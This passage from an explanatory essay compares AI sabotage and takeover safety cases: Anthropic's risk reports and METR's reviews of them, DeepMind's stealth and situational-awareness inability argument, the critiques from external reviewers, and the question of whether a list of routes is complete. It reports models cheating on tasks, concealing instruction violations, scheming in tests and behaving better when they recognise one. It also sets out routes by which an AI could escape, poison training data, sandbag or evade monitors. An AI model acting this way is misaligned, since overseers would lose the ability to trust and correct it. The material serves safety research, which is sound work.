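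### METR's first review

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the unredacted report and questioned Anthropic about it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk and that low risk on all nine indicates low sabotage risk overall. It agreed with claim 1 and "mostly" agreed with claims 2 and 3.

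METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that this might not be obvious from Anthropic's tests. Training might teach a model to conceal a bad goal or recognise a test in this way, and monitoring its written reasoning would then reveal little. METR did not think Claim 2, which covers only complex tasks, applied to reasoning this simple. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the content of Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR still considered this kind of hidden misalignment unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

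METR also criticised the complexity ratings, mainly those for targeted sabotage of research and poisoned training data. Anthropic had not explained how it arrived at them. METR pointed out that the difficulty probably depends heavily on the precautions Anthropic takes, and that current systems could conceivably carry out sabotage if it took none. If so, the complexity ratings partly measure Anthropic's defences, and a low-risk verdict on those routes is weaker evidence of what the model cannot do.

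METR had two smaller objections, one to the list and one to claim 1. It thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to how a model might steer safety researchers in unhelpful directions, as opposed to botching their experiments. It also thought very expensive scaffolding might let Opus 4 do many hour-long software tasks reliably, but it did not count this as strong evidence of danger, because reliable work at that length would probably still fall far short of what sabotage requires.

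### Eight routes for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. The company had committed to writing such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic again rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

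Leaks were no longer on the list, and the section on other routes does not mention them. Anthropic may have dropped them because it had considered them far removed from catastrophe. Without them, the list no longer had its clearest example of a route that takes one simple action. Anthropic also reworded its claim about other routes, now saying that its eight, together with others that involve similar risk factors and defences, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

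The new report had four general claims, and propensity came first:

1. Any model that Anthropic trained by its standard methods in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Limits on its ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, and to carry out complex long-term plans, made ambitious harmful actions very difficult under the existing safeguards.

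Capability limits now mainly supported other arguments. Claim 3 was a reason to trust the evidence about propensity, and claim 4 a reason to trust the monitoring. Capability limits were still rated directly on only one route, escape, where their rating had fallen from moderate to weak. On the route where an unauthorised copy runs inside Anthropic, they had been rated moderate for Opus 4 but were no longer listed as a reason.

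Claude was also doing more of the safety research. Anthropic had estimated that deliberate underperformance by Opus 4 was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to implement an experiment or safeguard. For Opus 4.6, it estimated that underperformance was unlikely to more than quadruple that time. Anthropic had rated its limited dependence on AI in safety research as moderate reassurance, but now rated it as weak.

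The capability evidence had become weaker. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning and a monitor could read that reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model this unreliable would almost certainly get caught if it had a real hidden goal, and said that a score above 60% would clearly be concerning. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of long tasks had become too easy to rule anything out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

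Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, extended the assessment to all the company's models and other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons. Its section on sabotage is nearly identical to the Opus 4.6 report, with the same eight routes and overall rating.

### METR's second review

METR reviewed a revised version of the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with the overall rating, and again agreed that low risk on every listed route indicates low risk overall. But it only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about the three routes on which Anthropic had rated lack of propensity as a strong reason for reassurance: underperformance in safety research, poisoned training data and distorted government decisions.

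METR doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to be relied on that heavily. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not used identical methods to look for cheating. METR marked itself "uncertain" about claim 3, that the model could not hide its goals.

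METR's other major objection was that Anthropic gave very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. METR did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. Five of the 16 respondents had first answered that the model probably could replace a junior researcher within three months, or already could. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

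In its earlier review of the February draft, METR had also asked Anthropic to state more clearly which capabilities sabotage requires, or how complex a task a model must manage to complete each route. It withdrew that objection after Anthropic revised the report, but still found too few testable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could do. Without such predictions, a reader cannot tell how close the model is to completing a route.

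METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer does not have it when deciding whether to release a model. The review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR said that in future it aimed to limit this power to removing sensitive information.

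### Mythos Preview could perform the tasks

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model the company had released only to selected customers. It covered six routes. Anthropic left out sabotage at other AI developers and in governments because few outsiders could use the model. It also broadened the threat model to include harm a model causes as a side effect, for instance by getting around a security restriction to finish a task and leaving a permanent weakness.

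Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview might perform all the tasks required for the six routes, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It would no longer make the strict inability claim for these routes. It generally stopped relying on capability limits, except for limits on how covertly and reliably the model could act.

Anthropic divided those remaining limits into three:

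- **Opaque reasoning** is the ability to work through a complex task without writing the reasoning down. Mythos Preview still did better on complex coding and mathematics when it could write out its reasoning.
- **Secret keeping** is the ability to avoid mentioning something while acting on it. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, the model's rate of unnoticed success rose to about 3.8%, from roughly zero for earlier models.
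- **Careful and decisive action** is the ability to pick the right moment and succeed first time. When testers told the model to attempt only tasks it was confident about, it attempted just one SHADE-Arena task, with a success rate of about 35%. The same instruction made it less successful in another test.

Anthropic considered this moderately strong evidence that the model could not reliably perform complex covert tasks. None of the tests matched the actions the routes require, and Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging. The tests may also have understated the model's ability because they put the secret in its instructions, where it may be harder to hide than a goal the model already has.

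Anthropic's overall argument now had two parts. In the alignment part, Anthropic estimated whether the model would attempt a route, and in the monitoring and security part, whether an attempt would succeed. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and was moderately confident that it would not attempt any of the six routes. However, the model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past technical obstacles. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, it was dishonest about doing so or tried to make it harder to notice.

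The escape route appears in all three model reports, and Anthropic's ratings for it show how the balance changed.

| Reason for reassurance about escape | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | Moderate | Weak | Not listed |
| Detection and monitoring | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Security of the model's weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Lack of propensity | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
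| Limited harm if it escaped | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The same decline appears across the lists. Anthropic had at least one strong reason for reassurance on four of the nine routes for Opus 4, three of the eight for Opus 4.6, and none of the six for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. The two parts of its argument make a weaker case together than they would if they were largely independent, because both use the tests of covert ability. If Mythos Preview is better at keeping secrets than it appears, it could both hide bad goals from the alignment assessment and evade the monitoring.

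### The rating rises

Anthropic published its second company-wide Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.

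Anthropic had conceded in April that a model might be able to perform every task on its list, so the case depended mostly on propensity, monitoring and the remaining limits on stealth. Incidents can weaken such a case even without new capability test results, because they are evidence of how models behave and how well safeguards work. The company also could not easily have restored the older argument with better scores. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguished between stronger and weaker models.

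In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed, though he found some of it alarming. He was moderately reassured overall, provided the company was not leaving out the worst.

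## Can one capability needed on every route replace the list?

Anthropic examined its routes one at a time, while Google DeepMind tried to rule out all routes together. If every route to takeover requires the same capability, showing that the model lacks it rules out all of them, including those nobody has thought of.

### One gap for every route

The ordinary argument needs a missing prerequisite on each route, and it can be a different one each time. The shortcut needs a single capability c that falls short everywhere:

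∃ c such that ∀ r ∈ R: c ∈ B(r) and m(c) < t(r, c)

The model has too little of one capability, c, that every route in R requires. R can include every route that would work, even those nobody has listed. In fault tree terms, c is a minimal path set with one member.

In the invented example, two of the three routes require stealth, but escape does not. If escape also required stealth of at least 5, a model with stealth 4 could not complete any of the three routes, however well it scored on everything else.

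The shortcut works only under four conditions:

1. Every workable route requires the capability. Checking the routes on a list cannot establish this, because the point is to cover routes that are not on it. The developer needs a general reason, based on what takeover involves.
2. The model falls short of the lowest level that any route requires. If an unlisted route needs stealth of only 3, a model with stealth 4 may be able to take it.
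3. Nothing can make up for the gap, such as another strong ability, a tool or a person who helps.
4. The tests are good enough to show that the gap is real.

If all four hold, the developer has only two probabilities to add: the chance that some workable route doesn't need the capability, and the chance that the model has it after all. If those are 5% and 2%, the chance that at least one route is open is at most 7%. By comparison, nine listed routes with a 1% chance each of being open can add up to 9%, before counting any unlisted routes. But if the model does have the capability, many routes may open together, and the developer has no other argument that they are closed.

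Stealth is a natural candidate because people will try to stop a takeover they can see, but this assumes that overseers would notice an unconcealed attempt in time and act. Situational awareness is another candidate because a model that doesn't know who checks its work or which systems it can reach would struggle to choose a plan that gets past its overseers.

### DeepMind's argument

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both candidates in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They assumed the model might be misaligned and asked whether it could cause severe harm by scheming while people inside the company used it. They expected any harm to come from sabotaged code, research or decisions.

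The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two claims support it, each with its own supports:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
   - It would need the stealth because people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, because the company will oversee AI at least as well as it oversees people, and because AI resembles people in the ways that matter here.
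   - It would need the situational awareness because experts agree that it would.
2. The model lacks at least one of the two.
   - It lacks the stealth because the proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires, and the model does worse on them than people do.
   - It lacks the situational awareness because a model that fails the proxy tasks does not have even the basic level, and this model fails them.

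The argument that every route requires stealth rests on an analogy with employees. Companies review their employees' code and monitor their networks, and DeepMind reasoned that this oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. By the same reasoning, an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

The argument treats stealth and situational awareness as both necessary, so a model that lacked either one could not complete any route. Suppose the doubts about the stealth half of the argument add up to 7% and those about the situational awareness half to 10%. A route can be open only if both halves fail. The chance of that is at most 7%, and only 0.7% if the doubts are independent. They probably aren't, because DeepMind tested both capabilities in much the same way.

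### How the models scored

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Like SHADE-Arena, the five stealth tests added a harmful side task to an ordinary one. They covered skills such as concealment, getting past an automated monitor and influencing a person's decision. A model passed if it did better than the top half of the people who attempted the same tasks. In the situational awareness tests, the model had to notice a limitation in its own setup without being told about it, then deal with it.

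The most capable models passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests. Across all the models, three of the eleven situational awareness tests had at least one pass, models solved two more only rarely, and no model solved the other six. The models showed some ability to influence a decision and to conceal something in a single step, but did badly on tasks that required several steps or long-term planning. They often failed the situational awareness tests because they did not notice a limitation or did not try to change anything.

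Phuong and colleagues concluded that the models were "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. They expected the case to cover immediate successors for up to four months.

The situational awareness scores support this conclusion better than the stealth scores do. The models passed two of the five stealth tests, which is not an obvious failure, and the argument relies on the failed tests mattering most. DeepMind also warned that its human comparisons "should be taken with a pinch of salt", because few people took part and their results varied a lot. It called some of its pass levels "somewhat arbitrary".

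### The doubts that DeepMind listed itself

Phuong and colleagues published a list of defeaters alongside the argument. Several concern whether a model would need top human-level stealth at all:

- A model might have some other superhuman ability, for example writing code that reviewers cannot understand. It could then do harm in plain view.
- It might act faster than people can respond.
- It might have many more opportunities to cause harm than an employee has, and so need less stealth.
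- The company might oversee AI less closely than it oversees people, especially if AI produces large volumes of code for people to review.
- Economic pressure might discourage the company from improving that oversight.

The others concern the tests. The tasks might be too hard or too specific, so a model could fail them and still be capable of real sabotage. The models might have done badly because of poor elicitation, sandbagging or awareness that they were being tested. The human comparisons were also weak.

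Better testing could settle some doubts about the scores, but none of the doubts about whether stealth is necessary. If a model can do severe harm openly because nobody can read its code quickly enough, a low stealth score does not rule out that harm. DeepMind called the defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating how likely any defeater was.

### What the outside reviewers did

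Six reviewers, most of them from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, spent about four person-months on the case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers keep challenging an argument until no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then checked it claim by claim, worked out their own routes to harm and weighed the evidence. They set out to show that the system was not safe.

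DeepMind explained its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents, so DeepMind may have done some of the analysis they found missing.

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover. Its text is about scheming, but its top claim covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research.

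The reviewers found little support for the claim about situational awareness. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. The reviewers read Cotra's report as supporting the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but not any particular minimum level. The paper by Ngo and colleagues also describes ways alignment can fail without situational awareness.

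The reviewers also pointed out that the case would be hard to keep up to date. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as an agent, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. DeepMind would therefore be trying to improve the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

### The reviewers' own routes to harm

To find out whether severe harm requires both capabilities, the reviewers described four kinds of route, which they call risk pathways, and judged what each requires. In the first two, the model damages a company's defences, and a later model may exploit the damage. In the other two, the model causes severe harm directly.

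| Route | Situational awareness | Stealth | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems | Probably necessary | Helpful, generally not necessary | Low to moderate, but rising |
| People rely on AI until they no longer understand what it is doing | Not necessary | Not necessary | High without strong oversight |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm by its own actions | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
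| An employee's mistake gives a model the chance to cause harm | Helpful, not necessary | Helpful, not necessary | Moderate without extra safeguards |

If these judgements are right, stealth is not strictly necessary on three of the four routes, so the shortcut fails. But two of the four are less relevant to DeepMind's argument, because Phuong and colleagues were writing about scheming. Relying too much on AI can lead to harm even if the model is perfectly aligned, and an employee's mistake can lead to harm that no model intended. Both routes still count against the wording of the top claim.

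The first route is more damaging because the model is scheming. The reviewers thought the model would need little stealth because there was too much AI-written code for people to check reliably. This is plausible, but the reviewers had no data on how much DeepMind's staff check or how often they miss something, and DeepMind had published none. Neither side can settle whether stealth is necessary without measuring how well the oversight works.

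On the third route, the reviewers argued that instructions, stored memories and access to tools may give a model much of the information it would otherwise have to discover. A series of actions may also add up to something harmful without any single action raising an alarm. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, and it may be more capable with its tools and memory.

The reviewers recommended that DeepMind try to show that a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, instead of at least one. Showing that a model lacks one of them proves little if the model might not need it. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might get the information it needs from its instructions. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or find people who are happy to help.

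The reviewers needed a list of routes to do any of this. A shared prerequisite spares a developer from showing separately that each route is closed, but the developer still has to show that every route requires it. The obvious way to test that is to look for a route that doesn't require it, which takes as much imagination as compiling the list.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

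The counter-case about testing is the most detailed. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check essentially whether the model notices that it must change a settings file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three truly different tests. A model that was aware of its situation could also fail these tests by giving up too soon or using its tools badly. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They considered two others weak evidence against it, and thought poor planning could explain the failures on the fifth.

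They weighed each result by asking whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

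They also argued that outside testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. Safety engineers typically want the probability of a severe failure to be around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate this from a system's behavior alone. No current inability case could meet that standard, so the objection applies to the whole approach more than to DeepMind's tests.

In the counter-case about human oversight, the reviewers challenged the comparison with employees. DeepMind did not specify who would review what, or how quickly anyone could step in. AI systems can produce more work than people can read, and many copies can share the same fault. The people checking the work get tired, and may trust a system more once it has a good record. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. If AI also helps to build the monitoring software, the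 oversight is no longer independent of the systems it monitors. Of the three counter-cases, this one matters most for the shortcut, because a model needs top human-level stealth only if the oversight is good.

The last objection is that product tests are not enough without evidence about the company. Results for one version of a model may not hold after an update, a model used inside the company might interfere with the testing software, and commercial pressure might weaken oversight. The reviewers noted that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never rely on product tests alone. This objection applies equally to a case argued route by route.

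### Can an accident refute a claim about takeover?

The reviewers' clearest counter-examples are two software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because people at both companies already had access to powerful systems and the ordinary checks failed.

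DeepMind's tree includes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage refutes that claim as written. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because it lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

The best reply for DeepMind is that causing an accident is much easier than carrying out a plan. Companies make huge numbers of software changes, and occasionally a harmful one gets through by chance. A scheming model has to identify a change that will serve its purpose and get that one through, without giving itself away with failed attempts.

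CrowdStrike's update also gave nobody lasting power, though it did enormous damage, and people were free to repair their computers. But to take over, an AI must keep its power while people are trying to take it back. It would probably have to act many times, and people would watch it much more closely after the first incident. The accidents show that destruction doesn't require stealth, but they are poor evidence that an AI could take over without it.

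This reply defends a narrower claim than DeepMind's top claim, which was about severe harm, and severe harm can fall far short of takeover. Without attempting takeover, a misaligned model could deliberately cause the kind of damage CrowdStrike caused by mistake, and the person reviewing its work might take it for an honest error. A single change can also prepare for a later takeover, as in several of Anthropic's routes, including the one in which a model leaves a hidden flaw for its successors. Such a change must stay unnoticed for a long time, but whether that takes top human-level stealth depends on how closely people look.

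The reviewers briefly mention a third case that is closer to scheming than the two accidents. The French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader concealed his positions. The reviewers attribute this to a failure of oversight rather than exceptional stealth. If they are right, the case is better evidence than either accident that DeepMind set the required level of stealth too high. However, the bank did discover the trader's positions, and he gained no lasting power.

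A model therefore plausibly needs stealth to complete a long route that people are watching, but it is doubtful that it needs stealth for a single harmful act. Anthropic's capability argument had the same weakness on leaks.

### From a safety case to a warning level

Google DeepMind kept testing for the two capabilities but gave the results a smaller role. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the claim that severe harm requires both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The report refers to five stealth tests but gives a score out of four, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier two out of five. DeepMind described the tests as an additional way of assessing misalignment. It did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting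 the risk because the research was at such an early stage.

DeepMind was also changing its general rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. An earlier version had experimental thresholds for instrumental reasoning, which DeepMind described as warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company would also address misalignment through its thresholds for AI research. In April 2026, DeepMind added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Such levels are set below the framework's main thresholds and are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

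Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the new level when its stealth and situational awareness mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth here means the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than top human-level stealth. The reviewers, whose paper is dated ten days later, suggested that DeepMind either lower the bar in its safety case or make a stronger argument that its oversight of AI agents works. The framework also makes the burden of proof clearer, because a model reaches the level if DeepMind is unsure whether it could undermine human control.

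The inability argument still applies below that level. DeepMind considers the risk acceptable if a model has reached none of the framework's levels, because the model should then lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

Once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, DeepMind must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including in its own high-risk uses of the model. It may consider the model's propensities as well as its capabilities and the defences against it. If the risk from internal use is too high, DeepMind must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can instead accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. The framework does not require a safety case until the higher thresholds.

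*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new rules, calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level. The old safety case had specific tests and pass levels, but it was doubtful whether they measured what mattered.

If DeepMind accepts a risk because of a model's propensities, it needs good evidence about those propensities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% under more adversarial testing. It also reports notably more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and usually behaved more safely when they did. Recognising a test is a kind of situational awareness that DeepMind's eleven challenges, which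 are mostly about changing settings, do not measure directly.

### The August 2026 reworking

Two of the reviewers, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, later worked on *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), which adapts DeepMind's case for an imaginary customer called RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, and wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The paper shows what happened when people tried to use the argument, though it is not an independent second opinion because the teams overlap.

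RobotCorp's standard is much stricter than DeepMind's. It defines unacceptable harm as any death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million. The target is a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that the agent causes such harm over three months of use, of which scheming may account for 1 in 40,000. The safety case addresses sabotage of the robots' software by citing the agent's inability to scheme, physical limits on what the robots can do, and checks on the agent's code.

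The team soon dropped DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because nobody had measured whether it does. RobotCorp, the imaginary company, instead assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as its best reviewer and has read the whole codebase. It must show what proportion of deliberately planted harmful changes its checks would catch. A test could prove its figure wrong, but the team had not yet gathered the evidence, so RobotCorp is deciding only whether to keep investing in the safeguards, not whether to start using the agent.

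The team kept the inability argument in the draft as extra support, although they rated several doubts about it as highly severe. They admitted it was somewhat incoherent to keep an argument they described elsewhere as flawed, and they expect to remove it from any future version. Many of the doubts that would defeat an inability argument matter less to RobotCorp, because the checks and physical limits do not depend on what the agent is unable to do.

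They also argued that DeepMind's case was really a control case, because it relied on oversight inside DeepMind that a customer who buys the model does not get. A true inability case assumes no oversight, so it would be very useful to companies that build products on other developers' models. But the team thinks such arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They point to a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which they say the agent displayed stealth and situational awareness.

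## How can anyone know that no route is missing?

Google DeepMind's shortcut would have covered every route, including those nobody had thought of, but outside reviewers found plausible ways around it. Developers therefore have to list the routes, and a list is good enough only if it includes every important one.

According to Balesni and colleagues, every inability argument that uses capability tests relies on the assumption that the capability graph contains every capability that could let the system cause harm in its setting. They say this is hard to verify because the range of harmful capabilities is vast and a new model may develop some that nobody had considered. They suggest investing heavily in threat modelling, involving a diverse set of experts and updating the graph as new research appears. But they concede that no agreed procedure exists for making sure a threat model is complete,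 so a developer who follows all this advice will have a better graph but still won't know how much is missing from it.

Clymer and colleagues don't require a red team to find every route, because they expect red teams to "inevitably miss threat vectors". To show that a red team is good enough compared with malicious people, the developer has to work out who those people might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. The developer can test how well the model plans to show that the red team is good enough compared with the model.

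### Three kinds of gap

The obvious gap is a missing route, one that would work but that nobody wrote down.

A list can also include a route but miss a way of completing it, such as escape with hired help in the earlier invented example. If the developer lists "escape" but works out the prerequisites for only one method, the route will look closed while another method is open. Reviewers can easily overlook this gap because escape is on the list.

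The third gap is a missing combination of dangers that look manageable separately but are serious together. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind's framework sorted risks into misuse, AI research and misalignment, which left no category for a mixture of misuse and misalignment. Balesni and colleagues leave misuse out of their threat model. Every safety case needs a scope, so exclusions like this are reasonable individually. But if one team assumes a malicious user and an obedient model, and another assumes a malicious model and honest users, neither will examine what happens when a misaligned model has a user who is willing to help it.

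In its August 2026 report, Anthropic separately assessed one such mixture, misalignment that someone engineers deliberately. It judged the risk to be low, reasoning that few people would have a motive and that they would struggle to get past its monitoring.

A route could also combine the access of many copies of one model. The reviewers noted that even if a company gives each copy only the access it needs, the copies may together have nearly as much access as a network administrator. Companies usually design their safeguards to stop a single disloyal employee. The reviewers did not know whether the copies could communicate with each other, and recommended checking this as companies use more copies.

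Clymer and colleagues' method includes a search for combinations. The developer divides everything it plans to deploy into subsystems, asks what each could do alone, and then what they could do by interacting. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten subsystems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a developer who deploys millions of copies can examine only a few typical arrangements.

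### How much an unlisted route matters

As an invented example, suppose a safety case lists nine routes, each with a 1% chance of being open, and the developer allows a 3% chance that at least one unlisted route is open. The chance that at least one route is open is then at most 9% + 3% = 12%. If the developer improves its tests and cuts the chance for every listed route a hundredfold, this upper limit falls to 0.09% + 3% = 3.09%.

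| Chance for each listed route | All nine listed routes | All unlisted routes | Upper bound | Share from unlisted routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 12% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 3% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 3% | 3.09% | 97% |

The first improvement lowers the bound by about two thirds, but the second barely changes it. After the first, the developer could lower the bound by 1.5 percentage points by halving the 3%, but by at most 0.9 by perfecting its tests of the listed routes.

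The 3% is the number with the least evidence behind it, because nobody can test a model on a route that nobody has described. To defend a low figure, the developer has to explain how it compiled the list or what all routes have in common.

Anthropic now treats this as a separate part of its argument. Its August 2026 report separates harm that misalignment could cause through eight listed routes from harm it could cause in other ways, and includes a claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The claim takes up about two of the nearly 60 pages on misalignment. Anthropic's case for it is essentially that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and that the eight routes cover the possibilities they came up with. In reviews of earlier reports, METR had twice agreed that low risk on every listed route indicates low risk overall. METR's judgement is useful expert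 evidence, but it does not provide a figure to replace the 3%.

### Comparing separate lists

One way to look for gaps is to compare lists that different groups have made. Balesni and colleagues describe seven scenarios, which they call non-exhaustive:

1. A model deceives its evaluators about its abilities or goals, so that they classify it as safer than it is.
2. It disables the controls on it, or copies its weights to servers it controls.
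3. It poisons the training data of a successor.
4. It sabotages safety research.
5. It influences the public, or a few powerful people, in its own favour.
6. It causes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by its own actions.
7. It sabotages military systems or gains control of weapons.

Anthropic's routes and those of DeepMind's reviewers only partly match this list. METR, a fourth group to compare, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

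METR found that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

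| List | What it has that the others lack | What is not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Deceiving evaluators as a route of its own, sabotage of military systems | Misuse, harm without scheming |
| Anthropic | Sabotage inside other AI developers | Military sabotage |
| DeepMind's reviewers | Over-reliance on a well-behaved model, employees' mistakes | Sabotage inside other AI developers |
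| METR | A limit on how large and robust a rogue deployment could be, across four companies | Sabotage by agents doing authorised work |

Some of these differences come from scope. Anthropic, for example, assesses chemical and biological weapons in a separate part of its report. But a developer who used any one of these lists would have missed something another group thought worth examining. All four include some version of a model operating outside its developer's control, which suggests this route is hard to overlook.

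METR's approach helps with completeness because nobody has to list every plan it rules out. Many plans, including some that nobody has thought of, would involve agents running without permission for a long time. All of those plans fail if agents cannot keep a large rogue deployment going. But a model could still sabotage research during its assigned work, without a rogue deployment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes asking more broadly whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. This question also covers authorised work, though it still assumes that somebody could catch a harmful act.

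### A route with no covert act

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future without any act of takeover, through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI. Their paper is a detailed account of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the passive form of loss of control.

The argument's premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more of this work, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them. The changes can reinforce each other, for example when companies that have automated their work use their wealth to influence the government. This can happen without any model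 deceiving anyone or seeking power, and each decision to replace a person may make sense to whoever makes it.

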